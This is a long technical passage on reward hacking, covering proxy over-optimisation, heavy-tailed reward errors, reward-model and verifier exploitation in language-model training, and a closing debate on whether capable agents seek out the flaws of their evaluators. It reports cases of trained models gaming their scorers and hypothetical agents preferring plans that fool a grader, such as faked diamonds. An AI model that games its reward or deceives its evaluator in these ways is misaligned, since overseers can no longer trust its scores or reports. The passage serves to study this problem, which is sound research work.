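Suppose θ is 30 degrees and the path lies in a plane. The proxy points straight up, and the true reward leans to the left. The policy moves up, meets a ceiling that slopes up to the right at 40 degrees, and then reaches a flatter part that slopes at 10 degrees. The table gives the gains per unit of distance, and its last column covers a true reward that leans to the right instead.

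| Part of the path | Gain in proxy | Gain in true return, leaning left | Gain in true return, leaning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the solid | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Along the 40-degree ceiling | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Along the 10-degree ceiling | 0.17 | −0.34 | 0.64 |

The true return can fall only where the ceiling is flatter than θ, meaning the proxy's gain per unit of distance is below sin θ, or 0.5 here. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this holds in any number of dimensions and derive a rule that stops training when the gain falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector, excluding any part of the reward that no policy can affect. The rule requires an upper limit on θ. Because the true reward could lie anywhere within that angle of the proxy, the rule stops training before the last part of the path, even if the true reward leans to the right and the true return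 would have kept rising.

Experiments testing this account used small gridworlds, trees and randomly generated problems. Each true reward had ten proxies, made by mixing in increasing amounts of an unrelated reward. As optimization of the proxy increased, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 cases. The values came from value iteration, so errors in a learned critic cannot explain the falls. The percentage is a poor guide to how often this happens in real tasks, because designers don't write rewards by mixing in random ones.

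Early stopping prevented the fall in every case, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10 to 44 per cent, depending on the size and type of problem. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If the assumed limit on θ is too low, the guarantee fails and the rule may not prevent the fall.

### When slightly wrong rewards do bounded harm

A simple argument limits the damage that a nearly correct reward can do. Suppose the received reward is within ε of the intended one for every state and action. Then no policy's return changes by more than ε/(1 − γ) when one reward replaces the other. At worst, the change makes the truly best policy look worse by that amount and the chosen policy look better by the same amount, so

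regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.01, an agent that perfectly optimises the wrong reward loses at most 2 out of a possible 100.

Singh and Yee's bound for action values has the same form, but its ε is an error in value. A reward error of 0.01 per step can make values wrong by up to 1, and for value errors of that size their bound is 200, which is too large to guarantee anything. A policy that is optimal for a wrong reward maximizes the total of that reward, errors included, over its whole path, whereas a greedy policy based on wrong values can repeat a small mistake at every step without its estimates ever including the total loss.

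The reward can be inaccurate in places, as long as it doesn't underrate the behaviour of some good policy or overrate that of the learned policy. The good policy could be a person's, and the designer can check how that person behaves. The condition on the learned policy is harder to meet because training moves the policy towards whatever the reward overrates.

The argument applies to a reward that gives slightly wrong amounts for the right things, but it is not useful for one that rewards the wrong things, such as the tray sensor, whose error on every drop is as large as the reward for a delivery. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find that in many realistic cases the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it matches the goal for familiar behaviour. For example, in a traffic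 simulator, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times when cars drive as people usually do. They therefore define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits, and count it as hacked if optimising it gives a lower true return than the base policy had.

Karwowski and colleagues instead measure the angle between two rewards, which gives no extra weight to the behaviour a designer has in mind. The angle can be large even when the rewards agree on nearly everything a base policy does.

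*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion than the simple bound. It proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect proxy will cause a catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information about the true reward went into the proxy. It also proves that some proxies can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, and it models this limit with a KL penalty. The catastrophe result is compatible with the simple bound if a reward that is nearly right in every possible situation would require an astronomical amount of information.

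### Why the tail of the error matters

Between a reward that is close everywhere and one that is wrong without limit, the outcome depends on how often large errors occur. Suppose each option has a true value V and an error X, both standard normal and independent, and the proxy score is U = V + X. Shrinking the score by its reliability, here 0.5, gives the average true value:

E[V | U = u] = u/2

An option with a score of 4 is worth 2 on average, and one with a score of 8 is worth 4. Higher scores overstate the value by more, but stricter selection still raises the average value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to normal variables that depend on each other. If V has variance a, X has variance b and their covariance is c, the slope of expected value against score is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). It is positive whenever the score and the value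 are positively correlated before selection.

The normal distribution gives this result because extreme values are so rare. A score of 10 is far more likely to come from a value and an error of about 5 each than from an error of 10 alone. If the error instead exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1, then an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 cases, while a normal value above 5 occurs about three times in ten million. Nearly all the highest scores then come from large errors, which are independent of V. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the average true value of the selected options returns to the average of all options as selection gets stricter. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, which is a little strong because the result is no worse than not selecting at all.

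El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. In their example, the goal is distributed evenly between 0 and 1. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value of the selected options rises to a plateau if the proxy's error is exponentially distributed, but rises and then falls back to where it started if the error follows a power law. With power-law errors, they estimate that a proxy whose correlation with the goal is 0.9 can become counterproductive when selection is stricter than about the top half, and that safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

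Heavy tails can also make a KL penalty ineffective. Suppose the base model produces an answer with an error of 1,000 once in a billion times. Raising that probability to 1 in 100 adds 10 to the average score, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If an answer with an error of a million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, raising it to 1 in 100,000 also adds 10, at a divergence of about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed error, a policy can reach any average score at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with essentially no gain in true value. With normal errors, raising the probability of an error of 1,000 standard deviations to 1 in 100 would require a divergence of about 5,000. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit.

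The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely both grow during training, which could still raise true value. The two open reward models they examined also looked light-tailed.

Other divergences penalize making rare outcomes common more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the example above, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to 100 million while the KL divergence falls. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a proxy more correlated with the true reward needs a weaker penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the related Rényi divergence to bound the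 inflated score. In its experiments, a Rényi penalty kept the proxy closer to the true reward than a KL penalty did.

### When the error depends on the value

The reassuring results for light tails assume that the error is independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this seems false in practice. They suspect that dependence between the two explains why optimising a reward model can lower true quality even when its scores look light-tailed.

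Their counterexample shows that the result depends heavily on the assumption. True values are standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore unbiased for every option and exactly right for the best ones. But the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors, so as selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected options approaches a limit no higher than 1. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 for every option, that average would rise without bound.

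Dependence between the error and the goal can make selection far worse than no selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is worse. Selecting for the proxy then drives the average goal towards minus infinity. A heavier tail is not always more dangerous when the error and the goal are dependent. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur with low values of the goal, and selection drives the goal to its minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail.

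A critic's errors can depend on the true value in this way. After training on expert demonstrations, for example, its errors vary most for bad actions, which the data barely cover. If the designer knows the range of possible returns, limiting Q̂ to that range removes the most extreme errors and never makes an estimate less accurate. Limiting a reward is riskier because it can change the task. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses. Even a limited Q̂ can still rank a bad action first, since the storeroom needed an overestimate of only 1.5 to rank above the far office.

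## Over-optimising learned reward models and verifiers

Developers often train a language model on a reward from another learned model, so the training optimises a proxy that contains errors. True quality tends to rise at first and can then fall. Experiments since 2022 have measured when the fall begins and how much later it begins with more data. Many developers have dropped the learned critic, which removes the critic's errors but leaves errors in the reward.

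### From human comparisons to a reward

A reward model r̂(x, y) gives a score to an answer y to a prompt x. It is usually a language model with an added output for a single number. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the training assumes that they prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)]))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

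The language model is the policy. Each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word, and the reward arrives when the answer ends. Reinforcement learning then maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the model before this training and β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution makes π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β), the same form as the improved policy in the 15-by-15 gridworld.

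Best-of-n selection works as it did for offline agents, with a reward model in place of the critic and whole answers in place of actions, and it needs no further training of the language model. The three-answer example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows how the same reward model can help at one n and harm at another. Answer C is rare and has the highest reward but the lowest true acceptability. Answers A and B are common, and A is better than B. The table applies best-of-n selection to this example.

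| Samples, n | Chance of returning C | Average reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four samples, selection mostly replaces B with A. With a hundred, the samples nearly always include C, which is then selected. A KL penalty delays the shift to C for longer, because C becomes more likely than A only when β falls below about 0.006.

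### The gold-model experiment

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every point on such a curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n selection or PPO, and recorded the gold score throughout.

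They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's average gold score to 0. With constants a and b that depend on the proxy, the gold score followed

- R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n selection
- R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for 4 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4, or about 150 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

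Larger proxies were more robust. As their size grew, b fell smoothly, so the gold score reached a higher peak. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about much larger models.

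Changing the strength of the KL penalty changed how far the policy moved, but the gold score depended only on the distance reached, so the penalty acted like early stopping. At a given distance, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

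They attribute the linear part of each formula mainly to ordinary noise (the regressional form of Goodhart's law) and the decline mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data (the extremal form). The fit alone cannot confirm this, but it does rule out independent normal noise as the only cause, because with such noise alone the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. Because the gold model defines the truth here, the experiment leaves out any difference between what people choose in a comparison and what they actually want.

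The decline also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

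### How much optimisation the data can support

The 2022 experiment produced no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL divergence and p the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

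σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term comes from the same bound on the maximum of normal variables as in the optimizer's curse. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so on average the policy cannot gain more than it would from the best of those 2pM answers.

Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation can add risk but cannot raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful K by log 10, or about 2.3, which for best-of-n selection means roughly ten times as many samples. The gain grows very slowly. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 per cent.

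Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M and 80 per cent for √M. The experiment therefore supports roughly logarithmic growth more firmly than the exact √(log M) form. The researchers also used gold scores to find the best number of samples for each proxy, which a developer with only the proxy cannot do.

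### Searching against an imperfect verifier

A verifier judges whether an answer to a problem is correct. If the verifier makes no mistakes, sampling more answers always helps. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 99.5 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer in 50 attempts.

With a learned verifier, the highest-scoring correct answer has to beat the highest-scoring incorrect one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this contest. Suppose that both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, with a higher mean μ_c for correct answers but a larger standard deviation σ_w for incorrect ones. Selection then helps at first, because the means matter most in a small sample. In a large sample the spread matters more, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero. The best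 incorrect score catches up at about

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If correct answers score one point higher on average than incorrect ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the safe number of samples, n*, is about 3,000 when incorrect answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25. When that standard deviation is 1.5, n* is only 7. The formula is rough because it ignores how common correct answers are, but it shows how sensitive n* is to the verifier's errors on wrong answers.

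The true reward does not always fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible courses for it: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Yano and colleagues obtain the same four. Whether a second sample helps depends on how the score of a random correct answer compares with that of a random incorrect one, while the long-run result depends on the upper tails of the scores.

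They also propose a stopping rule that fits two normal curves to the samples' scores and treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers. The rule needs no labels, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm that this curve represents the correct answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead changes the score, in the spirit of offline pessimism. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while accuracy with the cautious score kept improving.

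Training a policy can remove most of the benefit of using a verifier to choose among its answers. In experiments on GSM8K in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026), training raised the success rate of a single answer from 30 to 65 per cent. Choosing from 16 answers with the verifiers gave a success rate of 73 per cent before training but only 67 per cent afterwards, even though 93 per cent of the trained policy's sets of 16 contained a successful answer.

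### Rewards for steps and critiques

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which gives the policy more guidance than one score at the end but also more scores to inflate. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that policies trained on such rewards split their solutions into more and more steps when the reward included an average over steps, and reduced the whole solution to a single step under another scheme. It also reports that, without rules on format, a policy attempted the given problem and then appended a different problem with its solution, and the reward model gave the whole text the maximum score.

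The same thing can happen to a model being trained as a judge. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model learned to write critiques of answers and was rewarded for matching human critiques. When this reward was the share of human points covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A reward that also penalised excess worked better, but in long training runs the model repeated identical critiques. Its reward for critiques rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

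These faults were easy to see once someone read the outputs, and changing the scoring rules could address each one. Flaws in a learned reward model are harder to anticipate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of over-optimisation to a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

### Why test accuracy predicts so little

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on a test set of comparisons. In the three-answer example, the reward model ranks 92 per cent of random pairs of different answers correctly, because most of those pairs compare A with B. Yet a policy that fully optimises it always gives the worst answer. Accuracy weights errors by how often they occur in the test data, whereas optimisation moves the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, however rare they are in that data.

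Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how closely a reward model's accuracy tracks the results of optimising it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For every pair, they compared the gold score gained by optimising the proxy with the gain from optimising the gold model directly, to estimate regret. The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different regret.

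For PPO, accuracy was most informative on test pairs that compared very good answers with middling ones. For best-of-n selection, which changes the policy less, pairs of middling and poor answers were more useful. Including more answers per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same total number of labels. Gao and colleagues had suggested that two reward models with equal test loss would be equally robust, and had found weak evidence for it, but the later results count against relying on that.

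Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for a given data distribution, a sufficiently low average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however low, some realistic data distribution allows large regret. The required accuracy depends on how rarely the data include behaviour the policy might adopt. Similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

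Cieślak and Łubiński show that testing the reward model on the policy's latest answers can mislead. On GSM8K, an answer succeeded only if it was both correct and in the right format, and a separate verifier checked the format. During training, the rate at which this verifier scored a successful answer above a failed one fell from 92 to 51 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. It fell because the policy had learned the format, so nearly all the remaining failures were well formatted. Even a perfect format checker would have dropped from 92 to 52 per cent. The verifier still ranked badly formatted answers below successful ones more than 99 per cent of the time.

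A developer who saw only the falling figure might retrain the verifier on the latest answers, which contain hardly any badly formatted examples. In a separate test on descriptions of heart recordings, retraining in response to a falling figure made the verifier worse on answers from other sources. Keeping old failures in the training data prevented this.

### Errors that help

Test accuracy also counts errors that do no harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, and ask which answers gain probability during training. In the simplest case, the policy has a separate adjustable number for each answer, which determines how likely that answer is. This number changes at the rate

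π(y) × [r̂(y) − V]

where V is the policy's current average reward. An answer's influence therefore depends on its probability as well as on its advantage.

Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30 per cent, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The mediocre answer's logit grows at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37 and the best answer's at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, so probability shifts to the mediocre answer. As it does, the average approaches 0.8, leaving the best answer with a small advantage and a tiny probability. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall there for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer starts out rare enough.

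If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, the average drops to −0.98 and only the best answer has a reward above it. The policy then moves directly towards the best answer, so the error speeds up learning. Other errors make almost no difference, such as a wrong reward for an answer that the policy hardly ever gives, or a wrong reward that is still below the average. An overestimate can do harm without making a bad answer look best, because a moderately high reward is enough to slow the policy's improvement.

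The claim about rare answers holds only for a limited amount of training, though it holds for longer when the answer is rarer. Best-of-n selection with many samples can select such answers, as with C in the table. The theory also assumes exact gradients and a single prompt.

In one experiment, a language model had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for satisfying only one could lead the model to learn just the easy one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both let it learn both. But in some cases partial credit worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

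Shang and colleagues also adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore misrankings that should be harmless. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The correlation was higher in the 2024 study, probably because its reward models differed only in label noise, while these 13 came from many sources and could fail in different ways.

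### How a reward model's errors differ from a critic's

Policy optimisation exploits a reward model's errors as it does a critic's, but the reward model's errors do not spread through bootstrapping. A reward model is trained on people's choices, so a mistake about one answer affects its scores for other answers only through generalisation. Like other reward errors, however, these mistakes do not shrink when the policy acts on them. A fixed reward model therefore resembles the offline critic, whose errors the policy fits more closely in every round. The gap between proxy and gold scores corresponds to the gap between the original and the independent critic in the experiments by Brandfonbrener and colleagues.

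New comparisons can correct some of a reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of dividing training into k rounds and collecting fresh judgements for a new reward model before each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up, the final gold score is higher by b d log k, so four rounds would add about 1.4 b d. In this calculation, more rounds do not change the loss from ordinary noise. The formula cannot hold for every k, because the predicted gain grows without limit as the rounds get shorter.

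### Training without a critic

*GRPO-λ* (2025) explains why PPO's critic is hard to train for a language model. The reward often consists of a single right-or-wrong signal at the end, but the critic has to predict it accurately from every token before. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular through the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, does without the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives every token of answer i the advantage

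(rᵢ − r̄) / s

where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in four is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and that of the others is −0.58. *S3AC* (2026) also counts RLOO and DAPO among the methods that take their baseline from a group of answers.

This removes the critic's approximation error, but the advantages still contain the reward's errors. Subtracting the mean cancels only errors shared by all answers to a prompt, and dividing by s can magnify the remaining differences. If a learned reward model gives slightly different scores to equally good answers, dividing by s makes their advantages as large as those in a group whose answers differ in quality. *CATPO* (2026) lists this kind of normalisation bias and a bias related to answer length among GRPO's weaknesses.

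Rule-based rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones, but they usually check only the result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a flawed argument that happens to reach the right answer receives the same reward as a sound one. GRPO then reinforces every token of the flawed argument equally.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a clear case of over-optimisation in a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO, which uses no critic. Accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier errors. Its answers also grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test set, accuracy dropped from 50 to 33 per cent between the 15th and 45th training steps, while the KL divergence rose only from about 0.001 to 0.007. A low reported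 divergence therefore did not rule out over-optimisation, though the figure for whole answers may be much larger, because training software often logs the divergence per token.

### What goes wrong when the critic stays

The opposite failure, a sound reward with a bad critic, also occurs in language models. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a model on competition mathematics, with a reward from a rule that checked the final answer. The model's solutions soon became much shorter and its results got worse. The rule did not favour short solutions, so the researchers examined the critic.

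Yuan and colleagues had started the critic as a copy of a reward model, which is common practice. A critic should predict how an unfinished answer will turn out, but a reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Suppose a half-written solution has a 60 per cent chance of ending correctly if continued and a 30 per cent chance of being right if stopped at once. If the critic values the half-written solution at 0.2, an estimate that relies on the critic favours stopping. Yuan and colleagues found that this error gave earlier tokens larger advantages, which pushed the policy towards short answers.

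Bootstrapping caused another problem. PPO usually estimates an advantage by adding up the changes in the critic's value along the answer, plus any rewards, and multiplying each later term by another factor of λ. With λ = 0.95, a reward 200 tokens ahead has a weight of about 0.00004 in the critic's training target, so the critic learns almost nothing from it about the early tokens. The remedy was to train the critic on complete answers from a fixed policy before the main training, and to keep λ = 1 for the critic's targets afterwards. The score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025) adopted both changes. According to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), the Open-Reasoner-Zero project also succeeded with PPO by setting λ = 1 throughout, with a simple rule-based reward and no KL penalty.

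PPO depends less directly on its critic than DDPG or SAC does, and the critic keeps receiving the outcomes of new answers. But collecting more answers for each update does not remove the bias. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, describe the effect by how closely an update points in the direction that would raise the true expected reward fastest. With B answers per update, the expected cosine of the angle between the two directions is roughly

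c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here ν measures noise, which a larger batch averages out, and c measures how closely the average update follows the right direction. A critic typically lowers both. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 answers, PPO's cosine is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. The two are equal at 1,500 answers. With 10,000 answers, PPO's is 0.80 and GRPO's is 0.95.

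More than 1,200 training runs broadly followed this pattern. PPO did better than GRPO at most of the smallest batch sizes. GRPO overtook the version of PPO that bootstrapped most heavily in six of seven settings, but it usually only matched or trailed the versions that bootstrapped lightly. Longer tasks favoured the critic. In a simulated pendulum task, GRPO overtook the heavily bootstrapped version at a batch size of 4 when the task lasted 5 steps, but only at 65,536 when it lasted 200 steps.

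When language models worked in a computer terminal over many turns, PPO outperformed GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the two tied at 2,048. PPO with the smallest batch matched GRPO with 512 answers while using about a quarter of the compute. Wei and colleagues gave their critics information that the policy did not have, such as reference solutions or the tests that graded the task, so critics without it might do less well.

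## Does a trained policy seek out its critic's errors?

Policies trained on an estimated value function drift towards actions that it overestimates, and language models drift towards answers that a reward model overrates. Some writers on AI safety go further and argue that a capable agent will seek out the flaws of whatever evaluates it, so the evaluator must give sound verdicts even on inputs designed to fool it. Their opponents accept that training can select for errors but deny that the trained agent searches for them.

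### Goodhart's curse as an argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, defines it for a proxy U that is meant to match true values V. A powerful agent that optimises U will implicitly seek out places where U is higher than V. It needs no ill will, because very high values of U are simply where large errors are most likely. The argument has five premises:

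1. The evaluator has errors.
2. Training or planning selects for high evaluations.
3. The search reaches options where the errors are large.
4. These errors outweigh the real differences in value between options.
5. Nothing corrects the errors in time.

If all five conditions hold, the agent chooses a bad option that the evaluator rates highly. A more capable agent does worse, because it searches more widely and finds smaller loopholes.

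Much of the debate took place on the online forum LessWrong. The opening post of one thread, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, asked where the pressure to break an AI system's safety would come from if nobody was attacking it.

Nobody in the thread disputes that evaluators have errors, but one answer argues that most errors are harmless. It argues that people's values contain errors too, and that people manage because they don't seek out the things they would most overrate. It also imagines a 30,000-word book that a genie has optimised to convince its reader that it solves the alignment problem. Few people would trust such a book. The example supports both sides, since it shows that human judgement is easy to fool and also that people know to avoid what would fool them.

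The objection to the second premise is that selecting a policy for high evaluations doesn't make it aim at them. In another answer, the example is the language model GPT-3. Training put enormous pressure on it to reduce its prediction error, yet it would not choose the most predictable text if it could pick its own training data. The reply is that taking a maximum is enough to produce the optimizer's curse, whatever the policy aims at. That settles the matter for options that training or planning compares, but not for what the policy does in a situation that training never included.

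Whether the search reaches large errors depends on where the options come from. One participant, cfoster0, compares planning to choosing pictures of faces with an unreliable face detector. A search over all possible images would find meaningless patterns with extremely high scores. But if a generator trained on real photographs produces 10,000 images, the five highest-scoring ones will probably still show faces. DaemonicSigil, who defends the need for robustness, accepts this as long as the generator rarely produces an image that fools the detector. As with best-of-M selection, even a rare image will turn up in a large enough sample. Nobody in the thread knows how rare misleading plans are for a capable agent.

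Arbital acknowledges that nobody had convincingly stated when the errors outweigh real differences. It credits Scott Garrabrant with a counterexample: if the proxy and the goal are positively correlated normal variables, choosing the option with the highest proxy value is still the best strategy. Kwa and colleagues later proved theorems that supply some of the missing conditions, such as heavy-tailed errors.

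Arbital also notes that making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, but producing as many smiles as possible would mean filling the world with tiny molecular smiley faces, which involve no happiness. Achieving the goal can therefore score well on the proxy even though the proxy's maximum is worthless. This is a reason to expect moderate optimisation to help and extreme optimisation not to, though it doesn't let us predict where one becomes the other.

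An obvious objection to the last premise is that an agent can treat its evaluator as an estimate and improve it. Arbital replies by distinguishing U from T, the formal target that the agent is learning about. Experience brings U closer to T but does not reduce the difference between T and V. The difference between U and T corresponds to value error, and the difference between T and V to reward error.

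Its example is an agent that defines human values by some property of human brains. At first the agent knows little about brains, so it listens when people protest. Once it has scanned a brain in detail, it concludes that giving people heroin best meets its target, and it learns nothing new from their protests. Caution based on uncertainty therefore fades as the agent becomes more capable. The example assumes that the target is badly wrong and that the designers cannot revise it.

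### Turner's case against robust grading

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* that robust grading is unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural. Robust grading means using a scoring rule that holds up for every plan an agent could propose. Turner considers an agent that cares only about how many diamonds an extremely smart person thinks a plan will produce. This agent doesn't care about diamonds themselves, so if some plan would persuade the person without producing any, the agent prefers it. Making the grade the agent's goal therefore leads the agent to search for the errors that the grader has to withstand.

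Turner compares a child who wants his mother to judge that he works hard with a child who wants to work hard. Only the first child benefits from discovering what fools his mother.

In Turner's view, designers should use grades to train an agent. If they reward it for collecting diamonds, the rewards have to be right for what the agent actually does, not for every plan it could imagine. The rewards strengthen some of the agent's tendencies and weaken others, but high reward need not become its goal. Turner's argument concerns what the agent tries to achieve after training, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence that training exploits a critic's errors.

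However, the difficulty may only have moved. If designers mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds a few times, they will reward an interest in pictures, which a capable agent could then pursue with all its ability. Even correct rewards can teach the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where the agent has to collect a coin. The coin is at the right-hand end of the level by default, and the agents learned to run there. When the researchers put the coin in the middle, the agents typically ignored it. Varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agents collect it anywhere.

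CoinRun supports part of Turner's view, since the agent learned whatever had led to reward in the situations it met, and training it in more varied situations corrected its behavior. But it also shows that an agent can fail without searching for errors in its evaluator, so giving up robust grading would not remove that risk.

### Diamonds, fakes and blue paint

On LessWrong, DaemonicSigil and cfoster0 discuss whether an agent trained with an imperfect value function would try to exploit it. DaemonicSigil imagines "Liemonds", fakes that the value function cannot distinguish from diamonds and that take far fewer resources to make. An agent could get a much higher score from Liemonds than from any achievable number of diamonds, so DaemonicSigil expects a good planner to think of them.

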